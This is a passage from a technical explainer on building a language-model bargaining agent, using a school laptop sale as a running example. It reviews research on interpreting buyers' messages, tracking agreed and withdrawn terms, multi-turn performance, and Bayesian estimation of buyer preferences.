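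Large language models can do this kind of reading without special training, but published scores vary widely with the task. *Are LLMs Effective Negotiators?* (2024) found that GPT-4 understood negotiations best among the models it tested, but still had room to improve on most tasks. On some important comprehension tasks, smaller open models scored about the same as always guessing the most common answer.

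*Evaluating Multi-Turn Bargain Skills in LLM-Based Seller Agents* (Wang, Chong and colleagues, 2025) tested models as sellers on a second-hand marketplace. At each turn, the model had to identify the buyer's intent from 20 options. GPT-5-chat's F1 score was between 46 and 52 percent, depending on the length of the conversation. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B had the highest score, 55 percent. Accuracy was 83 to 87 percent for clear questions, such as whether a product was authentic, but below 20 percent for several rare or ambiguous intents.

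These figures probably understate how well the models understood the buyers. A language model wrote the conversations from assigned intents, and some of the categories overlap, so a sensible interpretation could be marked wrong. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may well do better. The test also doesn't measure whether a model extracts the right price or notices a condition, which matters more to an agent that has to calculate a reply.

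Simple keyword rules can also misread messages. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) describes an audit of 30 free-text negotiations between software agents, in which a keyword-based parser classified three as failures to agree. In two of them, the agents had agreed, but one pair never used the word ACCEPT and the other didn't put it on its own line, as the parser required. In the third, an agent contradicted itself by adding ACCEPT to its own counterproposal. A person who writes "Yes, 350, but can you make it one week?" creates much the same contradiction, and the agent should treat the message as a counteroffer.

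### Whether models notice when to ask

Language models often recognise an ambiguity without doing anything about it. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten models on 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous. When asked whether each question was ambiguous, most models recognised the ambiguous ones fairly well, often 60 to 80 percent of the time. When they had to answer the questions, they asked for clarification at most about 5 percent of the time. They asked even less when given relevant documents, which is worrying for an agent that reads each email alongside a price list and earlier correspondence. The models were older ones, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

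An agent that questioned the person whenever the model judged a message ambiguous would ask too many questions, since many of Su and Cardie's models also marked clear questions as ambiguous. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) likewise found that models with only prompting either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. More reasoning doesn't reliably help. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that ordinary reasoning models asked for fewer clarifications as they spent more effort on each problem.

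Specific training and explicit calculation both work better. *CLEAT* (2026) reports that a trained agent asked before answering on 85.6 percent of vague instructions and correctly judged whether a question was necessary in about 84 percent of all cases, vague and clear. In simulated cooking tasks where the agent didn't know the users' preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 percent of them without any training, compared with 44 percent for a model trained to ask, and it used about a fifth as many questions. *AM-Bench* (2026) estimates that agents with unclear goals would succeed about 15 percentage points more often if they received the information they asked for. These tests involved assistants helping a user, so they don't show how a buyer would react to questions during a negotiation.

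The safest design for a bargaining agent has the model list the possible readings of a message and ordinary code work out the reply to each. The agent considers asking a question only if the replies differ, so the decision doesn't depend on the model's habits. The design fails if the model overlooks a reading. Tang and colleagues found that larger models identified more of the valid interpretations of a question, but even the strongest missed many. If the terms come from a fixed list, the code can find the missing readings by going through every delivery time and warranty the person hasn't ruled out. It can't do this for a request outside the list, such as collecting the school's old laptops, so the agent still depends on the model to notice what the person has left unclear.

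## Keeping track of what is agreed, open and withdrawn

Once the agent knows what the person has just offered, accepted or refused, it has to work out how that changes the deal before it can reply. Under the alternating-offers protocol, the agent has almost nothing to remember, since only one offer is open at a time and accepting it ends the negotiation. But in an email exchange, the two sides might agree on a price on Monday, argue about delivery on Tuesday and return to an older price on Wednesday. The agent therefore needs a deal record, a structured list of which terms are agreed, open, offered or withdrawn.

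### What the record holds and how it changes

A usable record contains the history of offers and the current status of each term. After the buyer's "350, and we need them sooner", the history of the laptop sale has three entries.

| Offer | Made by | Price | Delivery | Warranty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent | €380 | Four weeks | Two years | Withdrawn |
| 2 | Agent | €365 | Four weeks | Two years | Countered |
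| 3 | Buyer | €350 | Under four weeks | Two years (carried over, unconfirmed) | Standing |

All three terms are still open. The agent withdrew Offer 1 by replacing it, and the buyer turned down Offer 2 by countering it. Offer 3 is now the standing offer, the latest one that the other side can still accept, although the agent would have to clarify the delivery date first. The old offers stay in the history because the buyer may later write "Let's go back to the 365," and the agent then has to know that €365 came with four-week delivery and a two-year warranty.

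Suppose the agent now makes Offer 4: €360, two weeks, one-year warranty. The buyer's reply could change the record in several ways.

| The buyer's reply | Change to the record |
|---|---|
| "Fine, let's do that." | All three terms agreed |
| "360 is fine." | Price agreed at €360; two weeks and one year still on offer |
| "One year is too short." | One-year warranty refused; price and delivery still on offer but not agreed |
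| "360 is fine if the warranty is two years." | Nothing agreed; new offer from the buyer of €360 and two years, with two weeks carried over |
| "We have to look at the price again." (after agreeing to €360) | Price open again, along with any term the agent gave in return for it |

A buyer who objects only to the warranty hasn't accepted the rest of the offer, so the agent shouldn't record the price as agreed. The record also needs to store links between terms. If the agent promised two-week delivery in exchange for €360, it has to reopen delivery when the price reopens. Otherwise the buyer keeps the faster delivery while renegotiating the price.

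If the agent makes its own moves through explicit commands, as the software did in the simulations by Bergemann and colleagues, code can record them directly, and only the person's messages need to be interpreted.

### A tracker that follows fixed rules

Mannekote and colleagues tested how far simple rules can go on job negotiations between an employer and a candidate. They gave their rule-based tracker the correct labels for every message, covering the kind of act and the terms and values in it, so it never had to interpret any text. The tracker keeps one set of pending offers for each side and a set of agreements. It works as follows:

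1. Start with all three sets empty.
2. Go through the conversation message by message, and through the acts within each message in order.
3. If the act is an acceptance, add the other side's pending offers to the agreements and empty that side's pending set.
4. If it is a rejection, empty the pending sets of both sides.
5. If it is an offer, add its values to the pending set of the side that made it.
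6. If it is anything else, such as a greeting, change nothing.
7. Return the agreements as they stood after each message.

The tracker got every term in the record right only half the time (joint accuracy). Its F1 score, which gives credit for each correct term, was 0.85.

Mannekote and colleagues don't break down the errors, but the rules make some of them inevitable. Suppose the agent has offered €365, four weeks and two years, and the buyer replies, "365 is fine, but four weeks won't work." The acceptance comes first, so step 3 moves all three values into the agreements. The rejection then empties the pending sets but leaves the agreements unchanged, so the tracker lists four-week delivery as agreed although the buyer has just refused it. If the buyer instead writes, "Four weeks won't work, but 365 is fine", the rejection comes first and deletes the whole offer. The acceptance then has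 nothing to act on, and the tracker misses the agreement on price.

Both mistakes come from treating an offer as a single block. Mannekote and colleagues recognise that people accept and reject offers in part, but the published rules have no step for this. They also have no step for removing an agreement, so a price that the two sides reopen stays listed as agreed. Old offers stay pending until someone accepts or rejects something, so if a candidate asks for a 10 percent pension and later for 20 percent, both figures are pending.

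A wrong entry usually stays in the agreements for the rest of the conversation, so one mistake can make many later records wrong. This helps explain why the tracker got most individual terms right but the complete record wrong half the time.

The same researchers also trained two versions of T5, an early Google language model, to track agreements from the text. At each turn, the model received the previous record and the last few messages, and wrote only the changes: insertions, deletions and replacements. The larger version reached a joint accuracy of 0.47 when trained only on the job negotiations, and 0.56 when first trained on MultiWOZ, a collection of conversations about tasks such as booking hotels and restaurants. This extra training raised the smaller version's accuracy from 0.32 to 0.50. With only ten negotiations for training, the best model reached 0.20.

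These models were tiny by today's standards, so their scores are mainly of historical interest, but the larger one slightly outperformed rules that had perfect labels. This suggests that the rules were a large part of the problem. Its output format is still useful because a language model that proposes changes to an existing record can delete an agreement when the person reopens it, and code can check each change before applying it.

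### Why the conversation itself is a poor record

Tests of long conversations show that it is risky for an agent to reread the conversation before each reply instead of keeping a record, even though today's language models can read a whole email thread at once.

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested 15 models on 600 instructions for tasks such as writing code, querying databases and solving maths problems. They gave each instruction either all at once or in pieces, with a simulated user revealing at most one piece per message. Performance fell by 39 percent on average when instructions came in pieces. The best runs were only modestly worse, but the gap between a model's best and worst runs on the same instruction more than doubled.

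When the researchers put all the pieces into one message as a bulleted list, the models scored about 95 percent as well as on the original instruction, so the wording of the pieces did not explain the weaker results in the longer conversations. In those conversations, models tended to guess at missing details, give a complete answer too early and then build on that answer even when it was wrong. They also gave too much weight to the first and last messages and neglected the middle ones.

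Having the simulated user repeat everything said so far in each new message raised GPT-4o's score only from 59 to 65, compared with 93 for the full instruction. As with the bulleted list, the model had all the information in one message, but its earlier answers were also in the prompt. This is a reason for a bargaining agent to write each reply from the deal record and the latest message, with most of the old conversation left out of the prompt.

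Researchers disagree about why models do worse in multi-turn conversations. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that the models misjudge what the user intends but keep their underlying ability. Either way, training can reduce the problem. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, trained small models to answer in a long conversation as they would if they had received everything at once. The models recovered 92 to 100 percent of their single-message performance.

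Ordinary releases have improved more slowly. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team retested models from the GPT-5 generation and found that the drop in accuracy had shrunk only from 39 to 33 percent. The team recommends having the model summarise all requests and starting a new conversation from the summary, which is close to what a deal record does at every turn. Laban suspects the drop would have been steeper if the simulated users had changed their minds, as people often do when they bargain.

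More recent tests include such changes. In *TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a simulated user took nine models, including recent ones such as Moonshot's Kimi K3, through 490 scenarios in which requirements accumulated, conflicted or shifted. The models passed between 43 and 60 percent of the scenarios. They did well at keeping track of several explicit requirements, which is most of what keeping a simple deal record involves. They did much worse when a series of small additions had made the whole request unworkable and the right answer was to say so.

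A buyer could put a seller in that position by asking for one-week delivery, then a three-year warranty, then free collection of the old laptops. Each request might seem reasonable, but at €350 the first two alone take the dealer below its floor. An agent that keeps a record can have code recalculate the dealer's net after every change, so the check doesn't depend on the model.

Models also have trouble returning to an earlier version of something. *MultiChallenge*, a test of long conversations by Scale Labs, a research group at Scale AI, has four parts, one of which measures how reliably models revise their earlier work. Gupta and Siegel (2026), in *MultiChallenge Update*, report that models averaged about 38.5 percent on that part and that the best reached 57.5 percent, the weakest results of the four. Newer models may do better. When the person says "Let's go back to the 365", the agent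 can avoid this problem by having code look up Offer 2.

### Withdrawn terms and forgotten promises

The record should include withdrawn offers, but showing them to the model that writes the reply can lead it to treat them as still in force. In *StateWise*, Varshney and Yadav (2026) studied conversations in which a user sets formatting rules, such as a word limit, and later changes or cancels some of them. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, followed 89 percent of the current rules in its first answer and 65 percent in its eighth. It also sometimes kept following cancelled rules.

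Giving the model a correct record of the rules in force raised its overall obedience from about 80 to 88 percent, but it still obeyed cancelled rules 15 percent of the time, about as often as with no record (13 percent). When the researchers added the cancelled rules under a heading with an instruction not to follow them, the model obeyed them 38 percent of the time. When the model had to write down the current rules before each answer, its list was correct 0.3 percent of the time and its answers got worse.

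Code can store every withdrawn offer and leave it out of the model's prompt unless the person refers to it. This precaution takes almost no effort, so it is worth taking even though larger models probably handle cancelled rules better and findings about formatting rules may not apply to prices.

Varshney and Yadav also trained the model to write the record itself. When tested on rules like those in its training, it listed them correctly 92 percent of the time, but it obeyed cancelled rules more than twice as often as before. Only further training against obeying cancelled rules solved this. A negotiating agent could likewise keep a perfect record and still break its promises.

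*Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026) reports that models abandoned agreements in a bargaining game. Two models shared a limited supply of resources, exchanged up to five messages each, and then separately submitted their purchases. If the purchases exceeded the supply, both got nothing. The models abandoned an agreement in 17 percent of all rounds, and in 42 percent of the rounds where they overdrew the supply. In some cases, a model proposed a split, got the other's consent and then worked out its purchase without referring to its own proposal.

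Showing both models each other's goals hardly helped. One pairing abandoned agreements in 13.8 percent of rounds, down from 14.8 percent. The exact percentages are uncertain because a language model did the labelling and agreed only moderately with human labellers. A selling agent can prevent abandoned agreements by having code copy the terms of the order from the record, so the model never has to restate them from memory.

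### NegoChat: settling one term at a time

The agent also has to use its record to decide what to propose next. NegoChat was an early agent that built up a deal term by term, and its language software interpreted 56 percent of people's messages correctly. Rosenfeld and colleagues based the agent on aspiration adaptation theory, the economist Reinhard Selten's account of how people make complicated choices. In this theory, people rank their goals by urgency, look for a good enough result on each, and accept less on some if they can't achieve them all, rather than calculating one overall score.

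NegoChat keeps the open terms in one stack and the settled terms in another. A stack is a list in which software adds and removes items only at the top. The researchers watched 16 pairs of people negotiate and put the open terms in the order those pairs typically raised them: salary, job description, pension, working hours, company car and promotion.

The agent also keeps a set of acceptable packages, which it recalculates every two minutes. It starts from the package that KBAgent would offer at that point. The set contains every package that is at least as good for NegoChat and not too much worse for the person. The agent then proceeds like this:

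1. If the person offers values for one or more terms, check whether any acceptable package contains those values together with everything already settled.
2. If one does, accept the offer and move those terms to the settled stack.
3. If none does, reject the offer and propose other values for the same terms.
4. If the person makes no offer, take the term at the top of the open stack. Find the best acceptable package that fits the settled terms and propose its value for that one term.
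5. If the person refuses, remove every package that combines the refused value with the settled terms, and try another value.
6. If no acceptable package fits the settled terms any longer, take the most recently settled term off its stack and reopen it.

In practice, NegoChat waits about 25 seconds between proposals, because people disliked getting them faster.

Rosenfeld and colleagues had 46 people, mostly university students in Israel, play an employer hiring the agent. Seventeen of the 19 who negotiated with NegoChat reached a deal, as did 25 of the 27 who negotiated with KBAgent. The others walked out.

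| Deals reached | KBAgent | NegoChat |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's average score | 435 | 487 |
| Average time | 1,017 seconds | 653 seconds |
| Person's rating of fairness (1 to 5) | 3.58 | 3.78 |
| Person's happiness with the result (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 3.10 |

The differences in score and time were statistically significant. Rosenfeld and colleagues also write that people were happier with NegoChat, but those who reached a deal were slightly less happy with it than with KBAgent. Including the people who walked out, happiness was 3.19 for NegoChat and 3.16 for KBAgent. The gaps in happiness and fairness are all small enough to be due to chance.

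The trial doesn't isolate the effect of bargaining term by term. KBAgent made one proposal every two minutes and did not try another if the person refused it, while NegoChat could make several in that time. Scores fell as time passed, so finishing sooner raised the score by itself. The 364-second gap is about three rounds. If each round of delay lowered the agent's score by about eight points, as in the 2013 experiment where KBAgent played the employer, speed accounts for about 24 of the 52 extra points. NegoChat may have been faster because people find single terms easier to discuss, or only because it spoke more often.

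### NegoChat-A: opening with a full package

*NegoChat-A*, by Rosenfeld, Zuckerman and colleagues, describes a successor to NegoChat that opens with a complete package. This first offer is meant to act as an anchor, pulling the final result towards it. If the person doesn't accept the package, the agent settles the remaining terms one by one, as NegoChat did. If the person is silent for 25 seconds, it proposes a full package again.

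NegoChat-A outscored KBAgent in both roles, averaging 464 points to KBAgent's 410 as the candidate and 407 to 356 as the employer. Both differences were significant, and NegoChat-A also finished sooner. Some of the gain came from worse results for the people it bargained with. People who played the employer and reached a deal scored 342 points against NegoChat-A and 378 against KBAgent.

It's less clear that the opening package was responsible. The original NegoChat averaged 452 points, a version that opened with a package but never repeated it averaged 467, and the full NegoChat-A averaged 470, but the improvements were not significant. With more games than in the first trial, the original NegoChat no longer had a significant advantage over KBAgent either (p = 0.14). The KBAgent games in the candidate role appear to be the same 27 as before, since their scores and times match, so only the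 employer role provides a new comparison.

If a person objects to a single term in the opening package, NegoChat-A treats all the others as agreed, which would be risky in a real sale. In the laptop sale, it would take "Four weeks won't work" as agreement to pay €365 with a two-year warranty, when the buyer may just have mentioned the biggest problem first.

### How fixing the price first can block a trade

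Rosenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that NegoChat-A ignores connections between terms and reopens them in a simple way. This can cause problems in the laptop sale. Suppose an agent that works like NegoChat sells the laptops, with price at the top of its open stack, then delivery, then warranty. It treats any package that nets the dealer at least €336 as acceptable.

The buyer offers €360, and the agent accepts because some acceptable packages have that price. The buyer then asks for delivery in two weeks. With a one-year warranty this would net the dealer €350, so the agent accepts again. For the warranty, the only term left, the agent proposes one year, but the buyer wants the two years that the agent's earlier offers included. Two years would net the dealer €335, which is €1 below its minimum, so the agent refuses. The buyer refuses one year because the price is already fixed, so the school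 would lose €10 of value per laptop and get nothing in return.

A deal that suits both sides does exist: two weeks and a one-year warranty at €348.

| Package | Net to the dealer | Surplus to the school |
|---|---|---|
| €360, two weeks, two years | €335 | €70 |
| €348, two weeks, one year | €338 | €72 |

Dropping the second year of warranty saves the dealer €15 and costs the school €10, so any price cut between €10 and €15 leaves both better off. The agent can't propose this because it has already settled the price. Under NegoChat's rules, it reopens delivery, the last term it settled, although two-week delivery is already the best choice for the two sides together. If it later returns to the price, it proposes a price alone, so it still can't offer a lower price in return for a shorter warranty.

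A less demanding agent would avoid the deadlock by granting the two-year warranty at €360. The joint surplus would then be €105 per laptop instead of €110, which is €200 less over the whole order.

### Settling terms one by one or all together

Trade negotiators often work under the rule that nothing is agreed until everything is agreed. Each side can change any term until the whole package is complete, so an early agreement on price can't block a later trade. The rule has drawbacks for an agent. A person who has spent three emails settling the price may see a request to change it as bad faith, and they can also go back on anything the agent has won.

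Theory doesn't settle which approach is better. According to M. Keith Chen, it depends on how likely either side is to walk out. Bac and Raff argue that when delay is costly and one side knows more than the other, the better-informed side will push for separate terms. Rosenfeld and colleagues cite theoretical work by Sofer and colleagues in which bargaining term by term can be the best procedure for two rational, self-interested agents. In the laptop sale, each side knows only its own figures, so it isn't obvious which is better informed.

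An agent can also discuss terms one at a time without making any of them final. In the deal record, it marks each settled term as provisional and notes what the other side gave for it. It says early on that the price depends on the other terms, and it makes offers that show this, such as "€360 with a two-year warranty, or €348 with one year." The buyer still has only one question to answer, and the agent learns something from the answer about how much the school values the warranty. When every term has a value, the agent sends the full package for confirmation.

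The NegoChat trials did not test such an agent, and it may lose some of the speed that helped NegoChat. Leaving the price until last is simpler and keeps most of the same trades possible, but the agent can't insist on that order. The pairs of people Rosenfeld and colleagues watched usually started with the salary, and the laptop buyer's first message also began with a price.

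## Working out what the person values

The deal record shows only what each side has offered. To find a good trade, the agent also needs to know what the terms are worth to the person. In the laptop sale, a second year of warranty costs the dealer €15 per laptop. The agent should include it only if the school values it at more than that, which the agent has to estimate from the buyer's messages.

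Johnson, Roediger and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing Common Errors Students Make When Negotiating*, found that human negotiators' results depended closely on how well they understood the other side's preferences. Some never asked for the information they needed, and others got it but didn't use it. Software seems to have particular trouble using it. Johnson and Gratch (2020) found that an agent that took people's indirect hints into account understood them better but didn't get better deals, and the language models that Cosentino and colleagues tested had the same weakness.

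### Statements, offers and answers

The agent can learn what the buyer values from the priorities they state, the terms they change or defend, and their answers to direct questions.

The buyer gives up nothing by making a statement, so statements are easy to collect and easy to fake. Some state a preference, such as "We need water", and others only imply one, such as "We like to go on runs". Both examples come from *Opponent Modeling in Negotiation Dialogues by Related Data Adaptation* (Chawla, Lucas and colleagues, 2022), a study of people bargaining over camping supplies. The school's buyer might write "Term starts on the first", which makes speed sound important without mentioning it.

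Some statements concern only the options at hand. In the flight-booking game in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (2022), one player wrote "american is the flight that i want". An agent can infer a lasting preference from this only by comparing that flight with the ones the player passed over. Another player asked for "the flight with the most stops", a preference that would carry over to the next set of flights.

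Offers are better evidence than stated preferences because the other side may accept them. Even so, the agent has to consider what the buyer was responding to. If the agent's offer already included a two-year warranty, a reply of "350, and we need them sooner" is weak evidence of how much the buyer values the warranty, because the buyer had no reason to mention it. If the agent proposes one year and the buyer insists on two, that is much stronger evidence that the warranty matters to them.

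The agent can choose the topic by asking direct questions. Almost everyone will say yes to "Does the warranty matter to you?", but "Would you take a one-year warranty for €12 less?" makes the buyer choose, and a yes suggests that the second year is worth less than €12 to the school. Language models have tended not to ask such questions. According to *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), active listening and empathetic probing made up 30 percent of people's bargaining strategies and under 5 percent of those of the models tested, which were small OpenAI models such as GPT-4o-mini.

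### From a remark to an ordering

The simplest way for an agent to use a statement like "Speed matters more than the warranty" is to rank delivery above warranty. Chawla and colleagues trained a model to work out such rankings from chat. In their data, two people playing campsite neighbours divided packages of food, water and firewood, each with a private order of priority. The model, based on Facebook's early language model RoBERTa, read the conversation so far and ranked the items by giving each a score. In training, it was penalised whenever a more important item did not outscore a less important one by a clear margin.

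The researchers had only 1,548 dialogues for training, so they also trained the model on the arguments participants had written for needing each item, and on negotiations over books, hats and balls, with those words changed to food, water and firewood. With this extra data, the model needed only half of the campsite dialogues to do as well as it had with all of them.

After five messages from the other person, the best version of the model got the full ranking right 63.6 percent of the time and the top priority right 82.8 percent of the time. Random guessing would get about 17 and 33 percent, respectively. On a sample of 100 dialogues, one of the researchers got 75 percent of the rankings right and the model got 66 percent.

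The model was less accurate when the two people had different priorities (60 percent) than when they had the same ones (69 percent). Chawla and colleagues explain that people who want the same things compete more and so talk more about their needs. This is a problem for a bargaining agent, because trading one term for another depends on the two sides having different priorities.

A ranking also leaves out amounts. A school could care more about delivery than about the warranty and still value the second year of warranty at €20, in which case the dealer should include it. The ranking also lists delivery as a single item, although cutting it from four weeks to two is worth €30 to this school and cutting it from two weeks to one is worth only €5.

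### From a remark to a probability

To include amounts, the agent can consider a few kinds of buyer, each with its own values, and estimate how likely each kind is. Suppose it considers two kinds, with all figures given per laptop.

| | Two weeks instead of four | Second year of warranty |
|---|---|---|
| Value to a hurried buyer | €30 | €10 |
| Value to a careful buyer | €20 | €25 |
| Cost to the dealer | €10 | €15 |

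Both kinds would pay for faster delivery, which fits "we need them sooner". They differ mainly in how much they value the warranty. If the two are equally likely, the second year is worth €17.50 on average, more than it costs, so the agent should include it. To net €350, as its last offer did, the agent would propose a price of €375 with delivery in two weeks and a two-year warranty.

Then the buyer writes, "Speed matters more than the warranty." Suppose 80 percent of hurried buyers would say this at this point, and 30 percent of careful ones. A careful buyer might say it because the offer already includes a two-year warranty and only the delivery needs fixing. Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each kind by the chance that this kind of buyer would make the remark, then divides by the total:

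(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.40 / 0.55 ≈ 0.73

The agent now puts the chance that it is dealing with a hurried buyer at 73 percent, up from 50. The second year of warranty is now worth about €14.10 on average, less than it costs, so the agent drops it and proposes a price of €360 with delivery in two weeks and a one-year warranty. The dealer still nets €350. The school, whose real values match the hurried buyer's, is €5 per laptop better off than with the first package.

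The decision was close. Dropping the second year is the better choice only if the chance that the buyer is in a hurry is above two-thirds, so hurried buyers must be more than twice as likely as careful ones to make the remark. If half of careful buyers would make it, the chance would rise only to 62 percent, and the agent should keep the second year.

The agent therefore needs reasonable estimates of how often each kind of buyer would make the remark. A dealer could get these from records of what past buyers wrote and what they eventually bought. If there are no such records, a language model can make a rough guess. *Where and What* (2026) describes a recommendation system that compares how likely a remark would be if the user liked an item with how likely it would be if the user disliked it.

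A direct question can be worth asking when a decision is this close. If the agent drops the second year and the buyer turns out to be careful, the two sides lose €10 per laptop that they could have shared. A question that settled whether the buyer is careful would be worth 27 percent of that, or about €109 on the whole order, some of which would go to the school. The same question would have been worth €100 before the remark, so the remark changed what the agent should offer without making the question less useful.

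In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) automated this kind of calculation. Their system follows the same rule as REVOIR and uses a language model to estimate the probabilities and simulate the possible answers to each question. In four kinds of task, including predicting which flight a user would choose, the system matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

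### Combining remarks with offers

*Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* describes a method that updates on remarks and offers together. The agent starts with a list of hypotheses about the other side. Each hypothesis gives a weight to every term and a score to every option. After each message, the agent proceeds as follows:

1. A language model reduces the remark to a target and a stance, such as "delivery over warranty, prefer".
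2. The agent calculates how likely the remark would be under each hypothesis, using a rule from the psychologist Duncan Luce in which the chance of choosing something equals its share of the total weight.
3. It calculates what the offer would be worth to the other side under each hypothesis, and compares this with what that side is probably holding out for in this round. The bigger the gap, the less likely the offer, following a bell curve.
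4. It multiplies the previous probability of each hypothesis by both results, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

In the laptop sale, the values in euros can serve as weights. Delivery accounts for €30 of the hurried buyer's €40 and €20 of the careful buyer's €45, so the rule gives the remark a probability of 75 percent for the hurried buyer and 44 percent for the careful one. The chance of a hurried buyer rises to 63 percent, which isn't enough to drop the second year.

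Suppose the buyer then offers €355 for two weeks and a one-year warranty. If hurried and careful buyers both value the basic package at €390, this offer would give a hurried buyer a surplus of €65 and a careful one €55. If the agent expects buyers to demand a surplus of about €65 at this stage, give or take €10, it raises its estimate of the chance that the buyer is hurried to 74 percent. If it expects them to demand €55, it lowers the estimate to 51 percent. The agent's inference is therefore only as good as its guess about the buyer's limit and ambition. The method doesn't estimate the limit, and the researchers suggest adding this later.

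The method also treats the remark and the offer as independent evidence, although a buyer may make both for the same reason. Similarly, if the buyer repeated "speed matters more than the warranty" in the next email, a second update with the earlier figures would raise the estimate from 73 to 88 percent, even though the agent had learned almost nothing new.

The researchers tested the method in a simulated dispute over building a sports facility. Six software agents, all using OpenAI's GPT-4.1, had up to 24 rounds to settle five terms. Only 3 of the 720 possible deals were acceptable to all six. When no agent explicitly estimated the others' preferences, all six agreed in 37 percent of 500 runs. The table shows the results when either the leading agent or all the agents made such estimates. The last column gives the mean squared error of the leading agent's estimates, so lower is better.

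| How agents estimated preferences | All six agreed, leader estimating | All six agreed, everyone estimating | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| From offers alone | 45% | 56% | 189 |
| Language model guessing the scores directly | 40% | 32% | 163 |
| From remarks and offers together | 46% | 62% | 159 |

Using remarks as well as offers gave the best results, but they were only modestly better than with offers alone (62 versus 56 percent), and chance would produce a gap that large about one time in twenty. There was practically no difference when only the leader made estimates, which is closer to a sale where only the dealer's agent makes them. The experiment measured whether the parties agreed, not how well each one did, and no people took part.

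The language model's direct guesses were nearly as accurate as the combined method but led to the fewest agreements when every agent used them. The researchers attribute this to the combined method's more balanced accuracy across the parties. But its errors for individual parties ranged from 99 to 217, compared with 96 to 238 for the direct guesses, so the difference in balance was small. The direct guesses may have changed too much from round to round, but the published figures are not enough to confirm this.

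### Why code should do the arithmetic

*BED-LLM* (2025) reports that when an agent asks a language model what the buyer probably wants, instead of calculating it with formulas, the resulting beliefs are often inconsistent with what the model has already learned in the conversation. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* reports that untrained models often fall back on simple rules, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option. A selling agent that made that assumption would keep cutting the price for a school that preferred to get its laptops two weeks earlier.

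*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) tested three versions of Google's small Gemma 2 9B model on flight recommendations. In each of five rounds, the model recommended one of three flights and then learned which one the user preferred. The researchers compared its choices with those of a program that applied Bayes' rule exactly. The original model agreed with the program about one time in three, the rate expected from random guessing. A version trained on the users' actual choices agreed 69 percent of the time, and one trained on the program's recommendations agreed 84 percent of the time.

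Larger models may do better without training. But the program is simple and, on this measure, right by definition, so an agent has little reason to use a model for the update. It can use the model to interpret the remark and code to calculate the update.

### What a round price suggests

The price a person names may be a clue to how far they will move. Backus, Blake and Tadelis (2019), in *On the Empirical Content of Cheap-Talk Signaling*, examined millions of eBay listings where buyers could offer less than the asking price. Items listed at multiples of $100 received offers 8 to 12 percent lower than items at nearby prices, but were 15 to 25 percent more likely to sell. The researchers concluded that some sellers use a round price to signal that they would accept less to sell sooner.

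The sellers' later behaviour fits this explanation. When buyers offered the same fraction of the asking price, sellers who had listed at a round number were more likely to accept, and asked for less when they countered.

Another possible explanation is that sellers of poorer items tend to choose round prices, and buyers can tell from the photographs that the items are poorer. To test this, Backus and colleagues used British listings that were also visible in the United States, where buyers browsing the site saw the price converted to a dollar amount that wasn't round. A round price in pounds lowered British buyers' offers more than American buyers' offers, even though both groups saw the same photographs. For items listed at £200, the difference was about £6.40.

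In the laptop sale, the buyer named a round price, €350. Backus and colleagues also found that sellers on eBay conceded less to buyers whose first offer was a multiple of $50, and they interpret such offers as a sign that the buyer would pay more. This evidence is weaker because it shows how sellers responded, not how much the buyers would have paid. The items were also collectibles, and a school's buyer may have picked €350 because it fits a budget. If 60 percent of flexible buyers and 50 percent of firm ones opened with a round number, the €350 would raise the chance that the buyer is flexible only from 50 to 55 percent. It would not show whether the school cares more about delivery or the warranty.

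### Buyers who want everything, exaggerate or change their minds

A buyer may write, "Price, speed and the warranty are all important to us." If hurried and careful buyers are equally likely to write this, it doesn't help the agent tell which kind of buyer it is dealing with. The agent can learn more from what the buyer gives up when the terms conflict, or by asking a question that names a price, such as whether the buyer would pay $200 more for faster delivery.

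People can also mislead without meaning to. Chawla and colleagues found that their model made mistakes when people talked only about their top priority, made small talk early on, or gave up something they wanted out of sympathy for the other person. The human expert found the last of these easier to recognise.

Other buyers mislead on purpose. *The Misrepresentation Game*, by Gratch, Nazari and Johnson, analyses how a negotiator can gain an advantage while seeming fair. One technique is the "fixed-pie lie", which is claiming to want the same things as the other side, so that giving some of those things up looks like a sacrifice that deserves something in return. *These Machines Want to Make You a Deal*, from the USC Institute for Creative Technologies, explains that the lie works because people expect one side's gain to be the other's loss, and so don't ask where the other side would compromise.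 *Predictive Models of Malicious Behavior in Human Negotiations*, by Nazari and Gratch, found support for this account in a large collection of face-to-face negotiations.

Suppose the school's buyer pretends that the second year of warranty is essential, although it is worth only €10 to the school. If the buyer then gives it up for €14 off the price, the school gains €4 per laptop. The dealer saves €15 on the warranty, so it still comes out €1 ahead. An agent that never pays more for a concession than the concession saves its principal can't lose money this way, though it may get a smaller share of the gain. But if the agent believes the buyer and offers €375 with a two-year warranty instead of €360 with one year, the school is €5 per laptop worse off than if the buyer had been honest.

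The agent can check what a person says against the offers they make and reject. Suppose a buyer who claims to be in a hurry turns down €360 with a one-year warranty and asks for €375 with two years. If the agent estimates that a hurried buyer would be €5 worse off with the second deal, either the claim or the estimate is wrong. *ASTRA* (Kwon, Hae and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar check to decide when to recalculate the person's preferences.

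The agent can also give remarks less weight from the start. Suppose half of all buyers choose their words tactically and claim to care more about speed 55 percent of the time, whether or not they are in a hurry. The remark then raises the chance that a buyer is hurried from 50 to only 61 percent, so the agent should keep the second year until it learns more. The Bayesian method's developers suggest adding a reliability weight that depends on how well someone's remarks match their offers.

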